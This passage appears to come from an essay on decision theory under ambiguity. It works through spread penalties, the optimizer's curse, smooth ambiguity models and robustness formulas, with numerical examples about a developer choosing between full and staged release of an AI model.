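Penalizing spread conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them cannot be better than both. Suppose two estimates have equal weight, and one option is worth 10 under the first estimate and 0 under the second, while another is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Each option averages 5 with a standard deviation of 5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 5 under *both* estimates, so it has no spread between estimates. A developer who penalizes spread would therefore rather toss the coin than take either option. This preference does look odd, because once the coin has landed the developer is left with one of the original options and would want to toss again.

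Still, the theorem assumes that the developer's own ranking follows an expected-utility rule, an assumption that an ambiguity-averse person rejects. It also does not determine the weights.

A more familiar argument for always picking the highest average, that luck evens out in the long run, is weak for a single irreversible release. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.4%, one full release has an average result of 6 with a standard deviation of about 117. Bringing the standard deviation of the average result down to 6 would take around 380 independent releases, and by then at least one catastrophe would be almost certain. A bad enough catastrophe would end the series before the gains could make up for it.

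Repeated releases don't average out the disagreement either. If the 4% estimate is right, the average result of many releases approaches −20, not 6, because the same error affects every release. The long-run argument better suits a government that decides many unrelated matters, such as vaccines and bridges, where the errors in one set of estimates are independent of the errors in the next.

### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

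The fullest attack on ambiguity aversion in economics is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, their 2008 draft, works through the examples using a borrowed test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it does not regret it after someone explains its implications without adding new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its own parts fail this test, because they are usually embarrassed once they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should also be embarrassed once they see what those choices imply for decisions made in stages.

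One of their examples uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The decision-maker values a bet by its average payoff under the least favourable mix. She can first pay 3 units for the right to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, she then bets on black or red, and wins 10 if she is right. Her possible plans have these values:

- pay, then bet on red: 6.67 − 3 = 3.67
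- do not pay, then bet on black: 3.33
- pay, then bet on black: 3.33 − 3 = 0.33
- do not pay, then bet on red: 0

So she pays, and if the ball is not yellow she bets on red. If the price had been above 3.33, she would have kept her money and bet on black. In both cases, she knows when she bets that the ball is black or red, and she can't recover any payment. Her choice of colour still depends on whether she paid, although economists teach students to ignore such sunk costs.

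The example assumes that she sticks to her plan. If she reconsiders after learning that the ball is not yellow, she may reverse the plan, as the developer did with its safeguards, and end up with less whatever colour is drawn. If she foresees the reversal, she may choose not to learn whether the ball is yellow, to keep herself from changing the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange, since a lack of information is supposed to be what makes ambiguity unpleasant.

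Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people make Ellsberg's choices out of habit. In ordinary life someone else can often rig the odds, so it makes sense to be wary of a bet when the other side may know more, and people carry this wariness over to an urn that nobody has rigged. A release decision resembles the rigged case in some ways, because attackers choose their targets after seeing what is available and developers have reasons to present their risks as low. Some wariness could therefore be rational even by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's standards. The natural response, though, would be to raise the estimates that someone may have slanted downwards. A penalty on all spread is blunter, because it also applies to disagreement that has nothing to do with slanted estimates.

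Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the strange behaviour reflects a known trade-off. Savage's sure-thing principle is equivalent to the combination of consequentialism (a choice depends only on what can still happen) and dynamic consistency (people carry out the plans they made). Anyone with Ellsberg's preferences has to give up at least part of one of these. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to end up with a result that is worse in every case, but thinks a person who foresees her change of mind can avoid that.

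He also denies that such a person dislikes information. In the example, she avoids learning about the ball only because she would then lose the ability to stick to a plan. If she could bind herself to a plan in advance, information could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. Likewise, if the developer could bind itself to safeguard A, it would have no reason to avoid the news.

This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but coherence has drawbacks, which Siniscalchi partly concedes. He has misgivings about giving up consequentialism. In his example, a person who does so can treat the same information about an urn as ambiguous or unambiguous depending on a prize she has already missed. He prefers to give up dynamic consistency, which leaves people looking for ways to restrict their own later choices. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, another reply to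 Al-Najjar and Weinstein, objects that many of their arguments do not apply to several newer theories of ambiguity aversion. These replies do not show that anyone must be ambiguity averse. Siniscalchi treats ambiguity aversion as a matter of taste, which is a weak justification for a regulator whose decision affects everyone else.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) question the use of Savage's axioms as a standard of rationality, which ambiguity aversion is supposed to fail. The axioms require beliefs to be consistent with each other but not to be supported by evidence. Someone can satisfy every axiom while believing that smoking is harmless. Similarly, a developer could put all its weight on the 0.1% estimate, value full release at 19 and still be consistent.

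Gilboa and colleagues' example closest to a release decision is a government considering war against a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The government's experts disagree about how likely this is, and the best decision is different if the chance is 90% than if it is 20%. They think it would be irrational to pick one of these numbers arbitrarily and go to war because of it. Instead, they say, the government could keep to a default such as peace unless there is good reason to depart from it, or adopt a cautious rule such as planning for the worst case. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, and suggest that in some situations no option is.

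Equal weights have the same problem. To show this, Gilboa and colleagues ask how likely it is that all "cydophines" are "abordites", two words the reader has never seen. Assigning a probability of one half seems neutral, and so does assigning one quarter to each of four ways the two classes might be related, but the two methods give different answers. The developer's weights of one quarter likewise depend on how its analysts happened to divide the possibilities into estimates.

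The objection that the weights are arbitrary is strong when they decide the outcome, for example when a small weight on a 20% estimate determines whether the release is full or staged. But it doesn't support a spread penalty, because the standard deviation uses the same weights as the average. If the weights are arbitrary, so is the penalty, and the developer also has to choose *k*. The argument from Gilboa and colleagues gives more support to defaults, or to rules that use no weights.

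### The optimiser's curse

The expected-value rule also tends to favour options whose value has been overestimated, because it picks the option with the highest estimate. This problem arises whatever the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are right on average across all the options.

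In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment would be about 2. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

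The optimizer's curse still applies to a release decision, even though there are few options and the errors in their estimated values are linked because they all depend on the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose the true chance is 1.56%, which makes full and staged release equally good at 4.44 units, and the analysts are equally likely to be half a percentage point too low or too high. If they are too low, the developer chooses full release and expects 9.44 units, which is 5 too many. If they are too high, it chooses staged release and expects 3.94, which is 0.5 too few. The analysts are unbiased, but the developer overestimates the value of its choice by 2.25 units on average because it tends to release fully when they have underestimated the danger.

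Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, the analyst pulls the estimate towards the value that comparable options usually have:

*corrected value = usual value + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − usual value)*

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true values of comparable options, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate. A noisier estimate moves further toward the usual value. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a second paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a hierarchical analysis, the analyst estimates the usual value and *τ* from the whole set of options instead of assuming them.

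Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a related correction in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. The correction reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. This is encouraging for organisations that evaluate many similar options, but a developer without a record of such evaluations would have to base much of the correction on judgement.

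The correction can closely resemble a spread penalty. Suppose comparable options are usually worth 0, with *τ* = 10, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10 for full release and 1 for staged release. Full release then has a corrected value of 3 and staged release 4.55, so the expected-value rule now selects staged release. A penalty of about *k* = 0.2 on the original figures would also have lowered the value of full release by 3 units.

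But the two adjustments have different purposes and can move the value in opposite directions. If comparable full releases had usually been worth 12, the same formula would raise the value of this one from 6 to 9, whereas a spread penalty can only lower it. The size of the correction also depends on how wrong the estimate is likely to be, which the spread between analysts may not measure. And if the developer has already used everything it knows to set its weights, including how often such estimates turn out too optimistic, the average needs no further correction. Subtracting a spread penalty from a corrected value therefore requires a separate reason, namely that the developer dislikes the remaining disagreement.

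## How a penalty on spread is derived

A developer who dislikes disagreement for its own sake still has to decide how much to subtract for it. Economists have derived formulas for this in two ways. In the first, they represent the dislike with a curve and derive a penalty on the variance. In the second, they work out how badly an option would do if the weights given to the different estimates were somewhat wrong. This leads to a penalty on the standard deviation or to an exponential formula, depending on how the developer bounds the possible error in the weights.

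### Averaging twice

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that averages twice. The decision-maker takes each risk estimate in turn and works out the option's expected utility, *Uᵢ*, as if that estimate were right. She then passes each result through an increasing function φ and averages again, using the weights:

*score = w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + w₃φ(U₃) + w₄φ(U₄)*

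If φ is a straight line, it does not change the ranking, and the decision-maker is ambiguity neutral, as *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) notes.

If φ flattens as values rise, a loss under one estimate counts for more than an equal gain under another. Suppose φ is the square root and two equally weighted estimates value an option at 0 and 100. The average value is 50, but the average square root is 5, the square root of 25, so the decision-maker treats the option as equal to a certain 25.

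The weights describe what the developer believes, and φ describes how much she minds not knowing which estimate is right. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a key feature of their theory. Two developers could accept the same ensemble and the same weights but make different decisions because one minds disagreement more. As φ bends more sharply, the rule approaches the worst-case rule, which depends only on the least favourable estimate. Klibanoff and colleagues treat this as the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion.

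Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the same rule from axioms about choices. They assume the decision-maker believes that data could reveal which probabilities are right. This assumption fits a release decision less well than it fits an urn. Anyone can draw and replace balls until the proportions become clear, but telling a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from a 1% chance could take hundreds of comparable releases.

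### From a curve to a variance penalty

To turn φ into a penalty, economists use the Arrow–Pratt approximation, which was originally a way to put a price on ordinary risk. Write an option's result as *m + d*, where *m* is the average and *d* is a surprise that averages zero. If the surprises are small, the utility of the result is roughly

*u(m + d) ≈ u(m) + u′d + ½u″d²*

Here *u′* is the slope of the utility curve at *m*, and *u″* is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative if the curve flattens. Averaging removes the middle term and turns *d²* into the variance. Average utility is therefore lower than *u(m)* by *½ × (−u″) × variance*. A small sure loss *c* would lower utility by *u′c*. Setting the two equal gives the sure loss that is just as bad as the risk:

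*c = λ/2 × variance, where λ = −u″/u′*

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, extended this approximation to the smooth ambiguity theory. The extension uses it twice. If estimate *i* is right, the option is worth about as much as a sure

*cᵢ = vᵢ − λ/2 × variance under estimate i*

The decision-maker does not know which of these four sure amounts is the right one, and she dislikes that too. She ranks them by φ(*u*(*cᵢ*)), so her caution now depends on the bend of φ as well as the bend of *u*. Call the combined caution *λ + θ*, where *θ* is the part that φ adds. Using the approximation again subtracts *(λ + θ)/2* times the variance of the *cᵢ*, which for small stakes is about the same as the variance of the *vᵢ*. So:

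*score ≈ average − λ/2 × within-estimate variance − (λ + θ)/2 × between-estimate variance*

The within-estimate and between-estimate variances add up to the total variance, which gives the usual form:

*score ≈ average − λ/2 × total variance − θ/2 × between-estimate variance*

The coefficient *λ* measures how much a developer dislikes the risk of a bad outcome even when the odds are known, and *θ* measures the extra dislike of not knowing which odds apply. A developer can have either dislike without the other. The simple variance rule in the invented example sets *λ* to zero, which leaves *θ/2* as the only penalty strength.

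The last term is zero if φ is a straight line, so that *θ* = 0, or if one estimate has all the weight. It is also zero if every estimate gives the option the same net value, which can happen even when the analysts disagree about the details. One analyst might see a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and another a 2% chance of losing 500. Both put the expected harm at 10, so their disagreement adds nothing to this term.

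Maccheroni and colleagues used the formula to divide an investment among a risk-free asset, a risky one and an ambiguous one, and found that more ambiguity aversion means less exposure to ambiguity. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and MacKay, 2026) uses the version with separate coefficients for the two parts of the variance, and assumes that the coefficient for disagreement is larger. In that paper too, cautious investors generally put less into risky assets.

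The formula treats *θ* as one fixed number. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) points out that standard versions of the theory hold perceived ambiguity and the attitude to it constant, however good or bad the option is overall, and develops a version in which they can vary. A developer might be relaxed about disagreement over a modest benefit but anxious about the same disagreement when the option as a whole looks dangerous, and a single *θ* cannot represent both attitudes.

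### Splitting the variance

Total variance is not enough to detect disagreement, as the example shows. For full release, the variance under a single estimate *p* is *1,000² × p × (1 − p)*:

| Chance of catastrophe | Variance under that estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.5% | 4,975 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 4% | 38,400 |
| **Average (within-estimate variance)** | **13,568.5** |
| **Between-estimate variance** | **235.5** |
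| **Total variance** | **13,804** |

If all four analysts had said 1.4%, the between-estimate variance would be zero and the within-estimate variance would be *1,000² × 0.014 × 0.986*, which is also 13,804. The totals must match because the overall odds for a single release depend only on the average estimate. A developer who penalizes total variance will therefore give full release the same score whether the analysts agree or disagree.

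The term with *θ* makes the difference. Let *λ* be 0.0001 and *θ* be 0.01, and assume that staged release makes the catastrophe a tenth as likely but no smaller. The scores are then:

| | Four different estimates | All four say 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release: average | 6 | 6 |
| Full release: penalty on total variance | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Full release: penalty on disagreement | 1.18 | 0 |
| **Full release: score** | **4.13** | **5.31** |
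| **Staged release: score** | **4.52** | **4.53** |

The developer chooses full release if the analysts agree and staged release if they don't, although the average and the total variance are the same in both cases. But disagreement accounts for only 1.7% of the total variance, so it changes the choice only if *θ* is far larger than *λ*. In the table, *θ* is 100 times as large. If they were equal, the penalty on disagreement would be about 0.01, and the developer would choose full release in both columns.

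### Doubting the weights

A worst-case argument gives a developer a reason to mind disagreement between estimates, which the variance formula does not. Even people with no special preference for certainty might accept this reason. The weights of one quarter are little more than a convention, so the developer asks how low the average could fall if those weights were moderately wrong.

To define "moderately", let the changed weights be *qᵢ*, and measure their distance from the original weights by the chi-squared divergence:

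*distance = (q₁ − w₁)²/w₁ + (q₂ − w₂)²/w₂ + (q₃ − w₃)²/w₃ + (q₄ − w₄)²/w₄*

All sets of weights within a distance of *k²* from the original weights form a "chi-squared ball". The developer scores each option by its lowest average under any set of weights in this ball.

Because the distance grows with the square of each change, the most damaging way to use it up is to spread the changes in proportion to how far each net value lies from the average:

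*qᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − k × (vᵢ − m) / standard deviation)*

These weights still add up to one, and their distance from the original weights is exactly *k²*. The average under them is

*m − (k / standard deviation) × variance = m − k × standard deviation*

This is the spread penalty in its simplest form, so *k* now has a second meaning: how far wrong the weights might be.

At *k* = 0.5, the weight on the 4% estimate rises from 25% to about 46%, while the weight on the 0.1% estimate drops to about 14%. Full release then scores −1.67 and staged release 3.83. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* recommends inspecting such worst-case weights, though it does not present them as anyone's confident beliefs. A developer who finds it absurd to give the 4% estimate a weight of 46% has set *k* too high. This test seems easier than deciding how many units of average value one unit of standard deviation is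 worth.

The same weights are worst for both full and staged release because the 4% estimate is the least favourable to both. Under these weights, the average chance of catastrophe is 2.17%. The cautious developer therefore makes the same choice as one who follows the expected-value rule but believes the chance is 2.17% instead of 1.4%. In this example, penalizing the standard deviation has the same effect as raising the average probability by *k* times the standard deviation of the estimates (1.53 percentage points). The choice switches at *k* = 0.10 because that raises the probability to 1.56%, the level at which full and staged release are equally good.

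This equivalence would not hold if an option were worth *more* under the pessimistic estimates, as spending on cyber defence might be. The worst case for that spending would be that the danger is small, while the worst case for the release would be that the danger is large, so no single probability could reproduce both scores.

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that the size of a set of candidate probabilities reflects both how much ambiguity the decision-maker faces and how cautious she is. The same is true of *k*. A value of 0.5 might come from someone with very little evidence for the weights, or from someone with better evidence who is more cautious. Klibanoff and colleagues' theory represents ambiguity and caution separately.

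#### When the formula overshoots

Weights cannot be negative, and this limits how far the formula holds. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the condition for a sample of equally weighted values, which in the terms used here is

*k ≤ standard deviation / (highest net value − average)*

For full release, the limit on *k* is 15.35/13, or about 1.18. Above that limit, the formula would give the 0.1% estimate a negative weight, and its score becomes too low. At *k* = 2 it scores full release at −24.7, but the option's value under the worst estimate is −20, and no average with nonnegative weights can be lower than that. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the general result for losses, which is that the worst expected loss over a chi-squared ball is never more than the mean plus the matching multiple of the standard deviation.

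In the example, the standard-deviation formula selects holding back when *k* is above about 3.0, although staged release is better under all four estimates. The formula gives this result because its derivation doesn't apply beyond the limit. A developer who kept the weights at or above zero would never hold back, since the lowest possible average for staged release is 2.

#### Other ways to measure the distance

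Other measures of how far the weights have moved can replace chi-squared divergence, and the choice matters less when the permitted changes are small. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that for a broad class of smooth measures, the worst-case result initially worsens in proportion to the standard deviation.

Measures outside this class can give a different penalty. If the developer limits only how much weight can move from one estimate to another, the worst change moves weight from the 0.1% estimate to the 4% estimate. Each percentage point moved lowers full release's expected net value by 0.39 units, because its net values under those two estimates differ by 39 units. The penalty then depends on the range between the best and worst net values, not on the standard deviation, and full release no longer ranks first after a move of about 4 percentage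 points.

#### Partial releases

The two penalties affect small releases differently. If the developer could release the AI model to any fraction of users, and benefits and dangers shrank in the same proportion, a release at a tenth of the size would have a tenth of the standard deviation but a hundredth of the variance. With a standard deviation penalty of *k* = 0.5, the release scores −1.67 at full size and −0.167 at a tenth, so the developer rejects it at every size. With *k* below 0.39, the developer would release to everyone. With a variance penalty of *θ/2* = 0.05, full release scores about −5.8, but a release to a quarter of users scores about 0.76.

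*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) distinguishes smooth rules from "kinked" ones. Under a smooth rule such as Klibanoff and colleagues', greater ambiguity aversion changes behaviour much as greater risk aversion does, so people reduce their exposure gradually. The standard-deviation penalty has a kink at zero exposure, which can make a person refuse even a tiny exposure. Developers who favour gradual release because they think small exposures carry little danger reason more like someone with a variance penalty.

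### Charging for changes in the weights

With a chi-squared ball, weights just inside the boundary count fully, while those just outside are excluded. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead used a penalty on distance from the original weights, drawing on engineers' methods for controlling machines that may not behave as expected. The developer imagines an opponent who can choose any weights to make the option look bad but incurs a larger penalty the further they are from the original ones.

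The charge uses relative entropy, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are:

*relative entropy = q₁ ln(q₁/w₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/w₂) + q₃ ln(q₃/w₃) + q₄ ln(q₄/w₄)*

If the price per unit is *c*, the opponent chooses weights to minimize

*q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + q₃v₃ + q₄v₄ + c × relative entropy*

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one estimate to another cannot lower the total further. This requires *vᵢ + c × ln(qᵢ/wᵢ)* to be the same for every estimate, so

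*qᵢ is proportional to wᵢ × exp(−vᵢ/c)*

Putting these weights back into the expression and writing *θ* for *1/c* gives the exponential form:

*score = −(1/θ) × ln[w₁exp(−θv₁) + w₂exp(−θv₂) + w₃exp(−θv₃) + w₄exp(−θv₄)]*

If the penalty for changing the weights is large, they stay almost the same and the score approaches the plain average. As the penalty gets close to zero, nearly all the weight moves to the worst estimate.

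At *θ* = 0.05, which is a price of 20, the weights and scores for full release are:

| | Original weights | Chi-squared ball, *k* = 0.5 | Relative-entropy charge, *θ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% estimate | 25% | 14.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.5% estimate | 25% | 17.7% | 11.3% |
| 1% estimate | 25% | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| 4% estimate | 25% | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Average under these weights | 6 | −1.67 | −8.1 |
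| Charge added back | – | – | 7.2 |
| **Score** | **6** | **−1.67** | **−0.90** |

For staged release, the same penalty for changing the weights moves the weight on the 4% estimate only to about 28%, because changing the weights lowers the score less there and a larger change would not justify the added penalty. Staged release still scores 4.54. The exponential form always implies positive weights, so it cannot overshoot as the standard-deviation formula does, and staged release never scores below 2, however cautious the developer is.

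The result is a special case of the smooth ambiguity rule, with φ(*x*) = −exp(−*θx*), so the developer's doubts about the weights and a preference for certainty lead to the same formula. Klibanoff and colleagues had derived the exponential curve differently, by requiring that adding the same amount to every outcome not change the ranking of options.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* points out that the axioms behind this family of rules leave the form of the charge open, so it does not have to be relative entropy. Bariletto and colleagues describe how a hard limit fits into the same family, with a charge that is zero inside the permitted set and infinite outside it. The standard-deviation and exponential penalties are therefore closely related, and a developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

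### Doubting the estimates as well

So far the developer has doubted the weights but treated each estimate as correct. The 1% estimate could also be wrong. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) examines a decision-maker who faces one relative-entropy penalty for departing from the weights and another for departing from the probabilities inside each estimate.

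If the two penalties have equal weights, the whole calculation reduces to an exponential formula applied directly to the outcomes, using only the average forecast. Hansen and Sargent had noticed that equal weights allow this simplification. Hashidate proves that only equal weights merge the two penalties into a single relative-entropy penalty. He also shows that only an exponential curve lets the scores reduce in this way.

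If the penalty has the same strength for both kinds of doubt, disagreement that leaves the average forecast unchanged no longer affects any decision, as Hashidate acknowledges. The formula is then unsuitable for a developer who wants to be more careful when analysts disagree. In the invented example, with both strengths set to 0.0005, full release scores 1.92 whether the analysts disagree or all say 1.4%.

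Using the same strength for doubt about the weights and doubt about the outcomes is also hard to justify when the losses are large. At a strength of 0.05, doubt about the weights alone reduces the score of full release from 6 to −0.90. Applying the same strength to the outcomes as well reduces it to about −895, because the opponent can then make the catastrophe nearly certain. Staged release falls to about −863, so the developer would hold the AI model back. Hashidate argues that the two strengths reflect different fears, one about the world and one about the decision-maker's own judgement in weighing her sources, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

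If the two penalty rates differ, no single measure of caution fits all the decision-maker's choices. When stakes are small, her apparent caution about an option is close to a weighted average of her two kinds of caution, where the weight on her caution about disagreement is the share of the option's variance that comes from disagreement. With *λ* = 0.0001 and *θ* = 0.01, her apparent caution is 0.00027 for full release and 0.00012 for staged release. An outsider inferring one number from her decisions would think she was more than twice as cautious about full release than about staged release, although her attitudes had not changed.

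Hashidate's example uses two economic forecasts. One gives a boom, a normal year and a crash probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. An investor with a claim that pays only in a boom is exposed to the disagreement, which accounts for about 10% of the claim's variance. If the claim pays in either a boom or a crash, she is not exposed, because the chance of payment is 70% under both forecasts. Similarly, two analysts could disagree about whether criminals or states would do more damage with an AI model but agree about the total. Their disagreement would then matter for a safeguard aimed at criminals but not for the release as a whole.

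These are mathematical results about an idealized decision-maker, and Hashidate offers no data on the two prices people actually use.

### How good is the approximation?

The variance form of the penalty keeps only the first two terms of a series expansion of the exponential form, so it is accurate only when outcomes are close to their mean. At *θ* = 0.05, the variance form gives full release a score of 6 − 0.025 × 235.5 = 0.11, while the exponential form gives it −0.90. As a result, full release ranks above holding back under the variance form but below it under the exponential form. For staged release, the scores are almost the same, at 4.541 and 4.540.

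Most of the gap comes from skewness, the tendency of deviations from the mean to be larger on one side. The average cubed deviation for full release is −3,646.5, because the 4% estimate lies far below the others. The next term of the exponential calculation is *θ²/6* times this figure, or −1.52, and later terms add back about 0.5. The variance form omits these terms, so here it understates the caution that the exponential form implies.

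The approximation is much better near the value of *θ* at which the developer's choice switches between full and staged release. That value is 0.0120 under the variance form and 0.0114 under the exponential form, so a developer deciding between those two options could use either form and would rarely notice the difference. The errors matter more for a very cautious developer, or for one deciding whether to release at all.

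The score of 0.11 is exact under a different measure of distance. Hashidate shows that if the imagined opponent is penalized for chi-squared distance instead of relative entropy, the score is exactly the average minus a multiple of the variance, as long as the coefficient on that distance is more than half the gap between the average and the best outcome. For full release, the coefficient must be above 6.5. At a coefficient of 10, the weight on the 4% estimate rises to 57.5% and the score is exactly 0.11. Across Hashidate's wider family of distance measures, the penalties agree on the variance term for small adjustments and differ first in how they treat skewness. So 0.11 is an error only if the developer wants the exponential form.

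The penalty on total variance is in much deeper trouble, because it deals with the catastrophe itself and not just with differences in expected harm. The table compares the exponential formula with its variance approximation when the developer applies each to the outcomes of full release, using the average chance of 1.4%:

| Strength, *λ* | Exponential form | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
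| 0.0001 | 5.29 | 5.31 |
| 0.0005 | 1.92 | 2.55 |
| 0.002 | −22.8 | −7.8 |
| 0.01 | −553 | −63 |

The variance approximation works while *λ* times the size of the loss is well below one, and the loss here is 1,000. Under the exponential utility curve, that loss is about as bad as 1,300 separate losses of one unit when *λ* = 0.0005, and as bad as 2.2 million of them when *λ* = 0.01. Few people would accept the second equivalence if it were stated that way. Neither column in the last row is a sensible guide, but the problem is harder to see with the variance approximation because its result looks moderate.

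A developer who can calculate the variance can also calculate the exponential form, since both use only the net values and the weights. With only a few estimates, there is little reason to use the variance as an approximation, except that it is easier to explain and to split into its sources.

Some losses have infinite variance. One example is a catastrophe that causes a loss of at least 100 units, where the chance of losing more than *x* falls in proportion to *1/x^1.5*. Losses like this are called heavy-tailed. The average loss is 300 units, but the variance is infinite, so with any positive *λ*, every option with any chance of such a catastrophe scores minus infinity. The exponential form also fails when applied to the outcomes, because the average of *exp(λ × loss)* is infinite. If four estimates each have a finite average, the between-estimate variance is finite, so a penalty on disagreement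 alone still gives usable scores.

Real losses have a ceiling, at least because there is a limit to what can be destroyed, but the variance still depends heavily on where that ceiling is. With a ceiling of 10,000 units, the average loss in this example is about 270. Raising the ceiling to a million increases the average by a tenth and the variance almost fifteenfold. The penalty on total variance would then depend mainly on an analyst's guess about the largest possible disaster, for which there is the least evidence.

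## Whether good surprises should be penalised

The standard deviation rises with good surprises as well as bad ones, so a developer who penalizes it can score an option lower because one of its possible outcomes improved.

Suppose the developer finds an extra use for staged release, perhaps in hospitals that can run the AI model only if attacks on it are very rare. The use is worth 34.1 units if the 0.1% estimate is right and nothing otherwise:

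| Chance of catastrophe under full release | Staged release | Improved staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 40 |
| 0.5% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Average** | **4.6** | **13.125** |
| **Standard deviation** | **1.535** | **15.57** |
| **Score at *k* = 1** | **3.07** | **−2.45** |

The improved option dominates the original, meaning it is at least as good under every estimate and better under at least one. Yet at *k* = 1 the score falls from 3.07 to −2.45. A developer following this score would prefer not to have found the hospital use. Having found it, the developer would hold the AI model back, even though the improved release has a positive net value under all four estimates.

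At *k* = 1, a small improvement in the net value under the 0.1% estimate would have raised the score, but once that value reaches about 6.35, each further unit of benefit lowers the score.

### Borch's objection

The insurance theorist Karl Borch made a general version of this complaint in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Each ticket has two equally likely payoffs, 25 or −5 for A and 45 or −5 for B. Nobody would choose A over B. But A has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, while B has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 25, so both score −5 at *k* = 1, and A scores higher than B at any larger *k*.

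Borch showed how to construct such a pair from any two different combinations of average and standard deviation that someone claims to find equally good. He concluded that no sensible person could rank options by those two numbers alone, and said he would keep teaching the method but warn his students not to apply it. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, because the argument proves only that a person cannot be indifferent between *every* pair of options with those averages and standard deviations. She might still reasonably be indifferent between some of them.

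In 1977 David Baron traced the fault to the shape of the utility curve. Ranking all options by average and variance while obeying the rules of expected utility requires a quadratic curve, *2ax − x²*, which rises until *x = a* and then falls. Someone with such a curve finds the two tickets equally good only if *a* = 35, halfway between 25 and 45, so she regards every unit beyond 35 as a loss. If no option can pay more than *a*, Borch's examples cannot arise. Johnstone and Lindley accept this defence but note that it excludes options with very high payoffs, which may be the ones the decision-maker cares about most.

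The fault can also lead people to choose less of something when it improves. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, calculated how much an investor with a variance penalty would put into one risky asset. When they raised the asset's payoff in the best of five states from 1.05 to 3 and left the other payoffs unchanged, her holding fell from about 2.1 times her wealth, partly bought with borrowed money, to 6% of it. By analogy, a developer choosing how many users to admit could admit fewer because one estimate had become more favourable.

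### How strong the penalty can safely be

These failures occur only when the penalty is strong enough. To find the limit, raise the net value under estimate *i* by a small amount *d*. The average rises by *wᵢd*, and the standard deviation changes by *wᵢd(vᵢ − m)/standard deviation*, so the score changes by

*wᵢd × [1 − k(vᵢ − m)/standard deviation]*

The bracket is smallest for the highest net value. No improvement to any of the net values lowers the score, at least at first, if

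*k ≤ standard deviation / (highest net value − average)*

This is also the limit beyond which the reweighting argument for the penalty would need a negative weight.

For ordinary staged release the limit on *k* is 1.535/1.3, or 1.18, so *k* = 1 looks safe. For the improved version the limit is 15.57/26.875, or 0.58, which *k* = 1 exceeds. The developer has to check the better of the two options. If the condition holds there, the worse option cannot score higher. This is because the score is a concave function of the net values, so a flat surface that touches it at the better option lies on or above it everywhere else. When all the surface's slopes are positive or zero, the surface cannot rise between the better option and the worse one.

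The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary for any one pair of options. At *k* = 0.6, the improved option still scores higher than the original, by 3.78 to 3.68. But a penalty of that strength is still flawed, because a version worth slightly less than 40 under the 0.1% estimate would score higher than the one worth 40.

A developer may want a value of *k* that is safe for every option it could ever consider. Suppose there are *n* equally weighted estimates and the highest net value lies *a* above the average. The other *n* − 1 must together lie *a* below it, and the variance is smallest when they share this shortfall equally. It is then

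*[a² + (n − 1) × (a/(n − 1))²]/n = a²/(n − 1)*

The standard deviation is therefore at least *a/√(n − 1)*, and any *k* up to *1/√(n − 1)* is safe. With four estimates, this limit is 0.577. The choice between full and ordinary staged release switches at *k* = 0.10, well inside the safe range, so this problem does not affect the earlier comparison between them.

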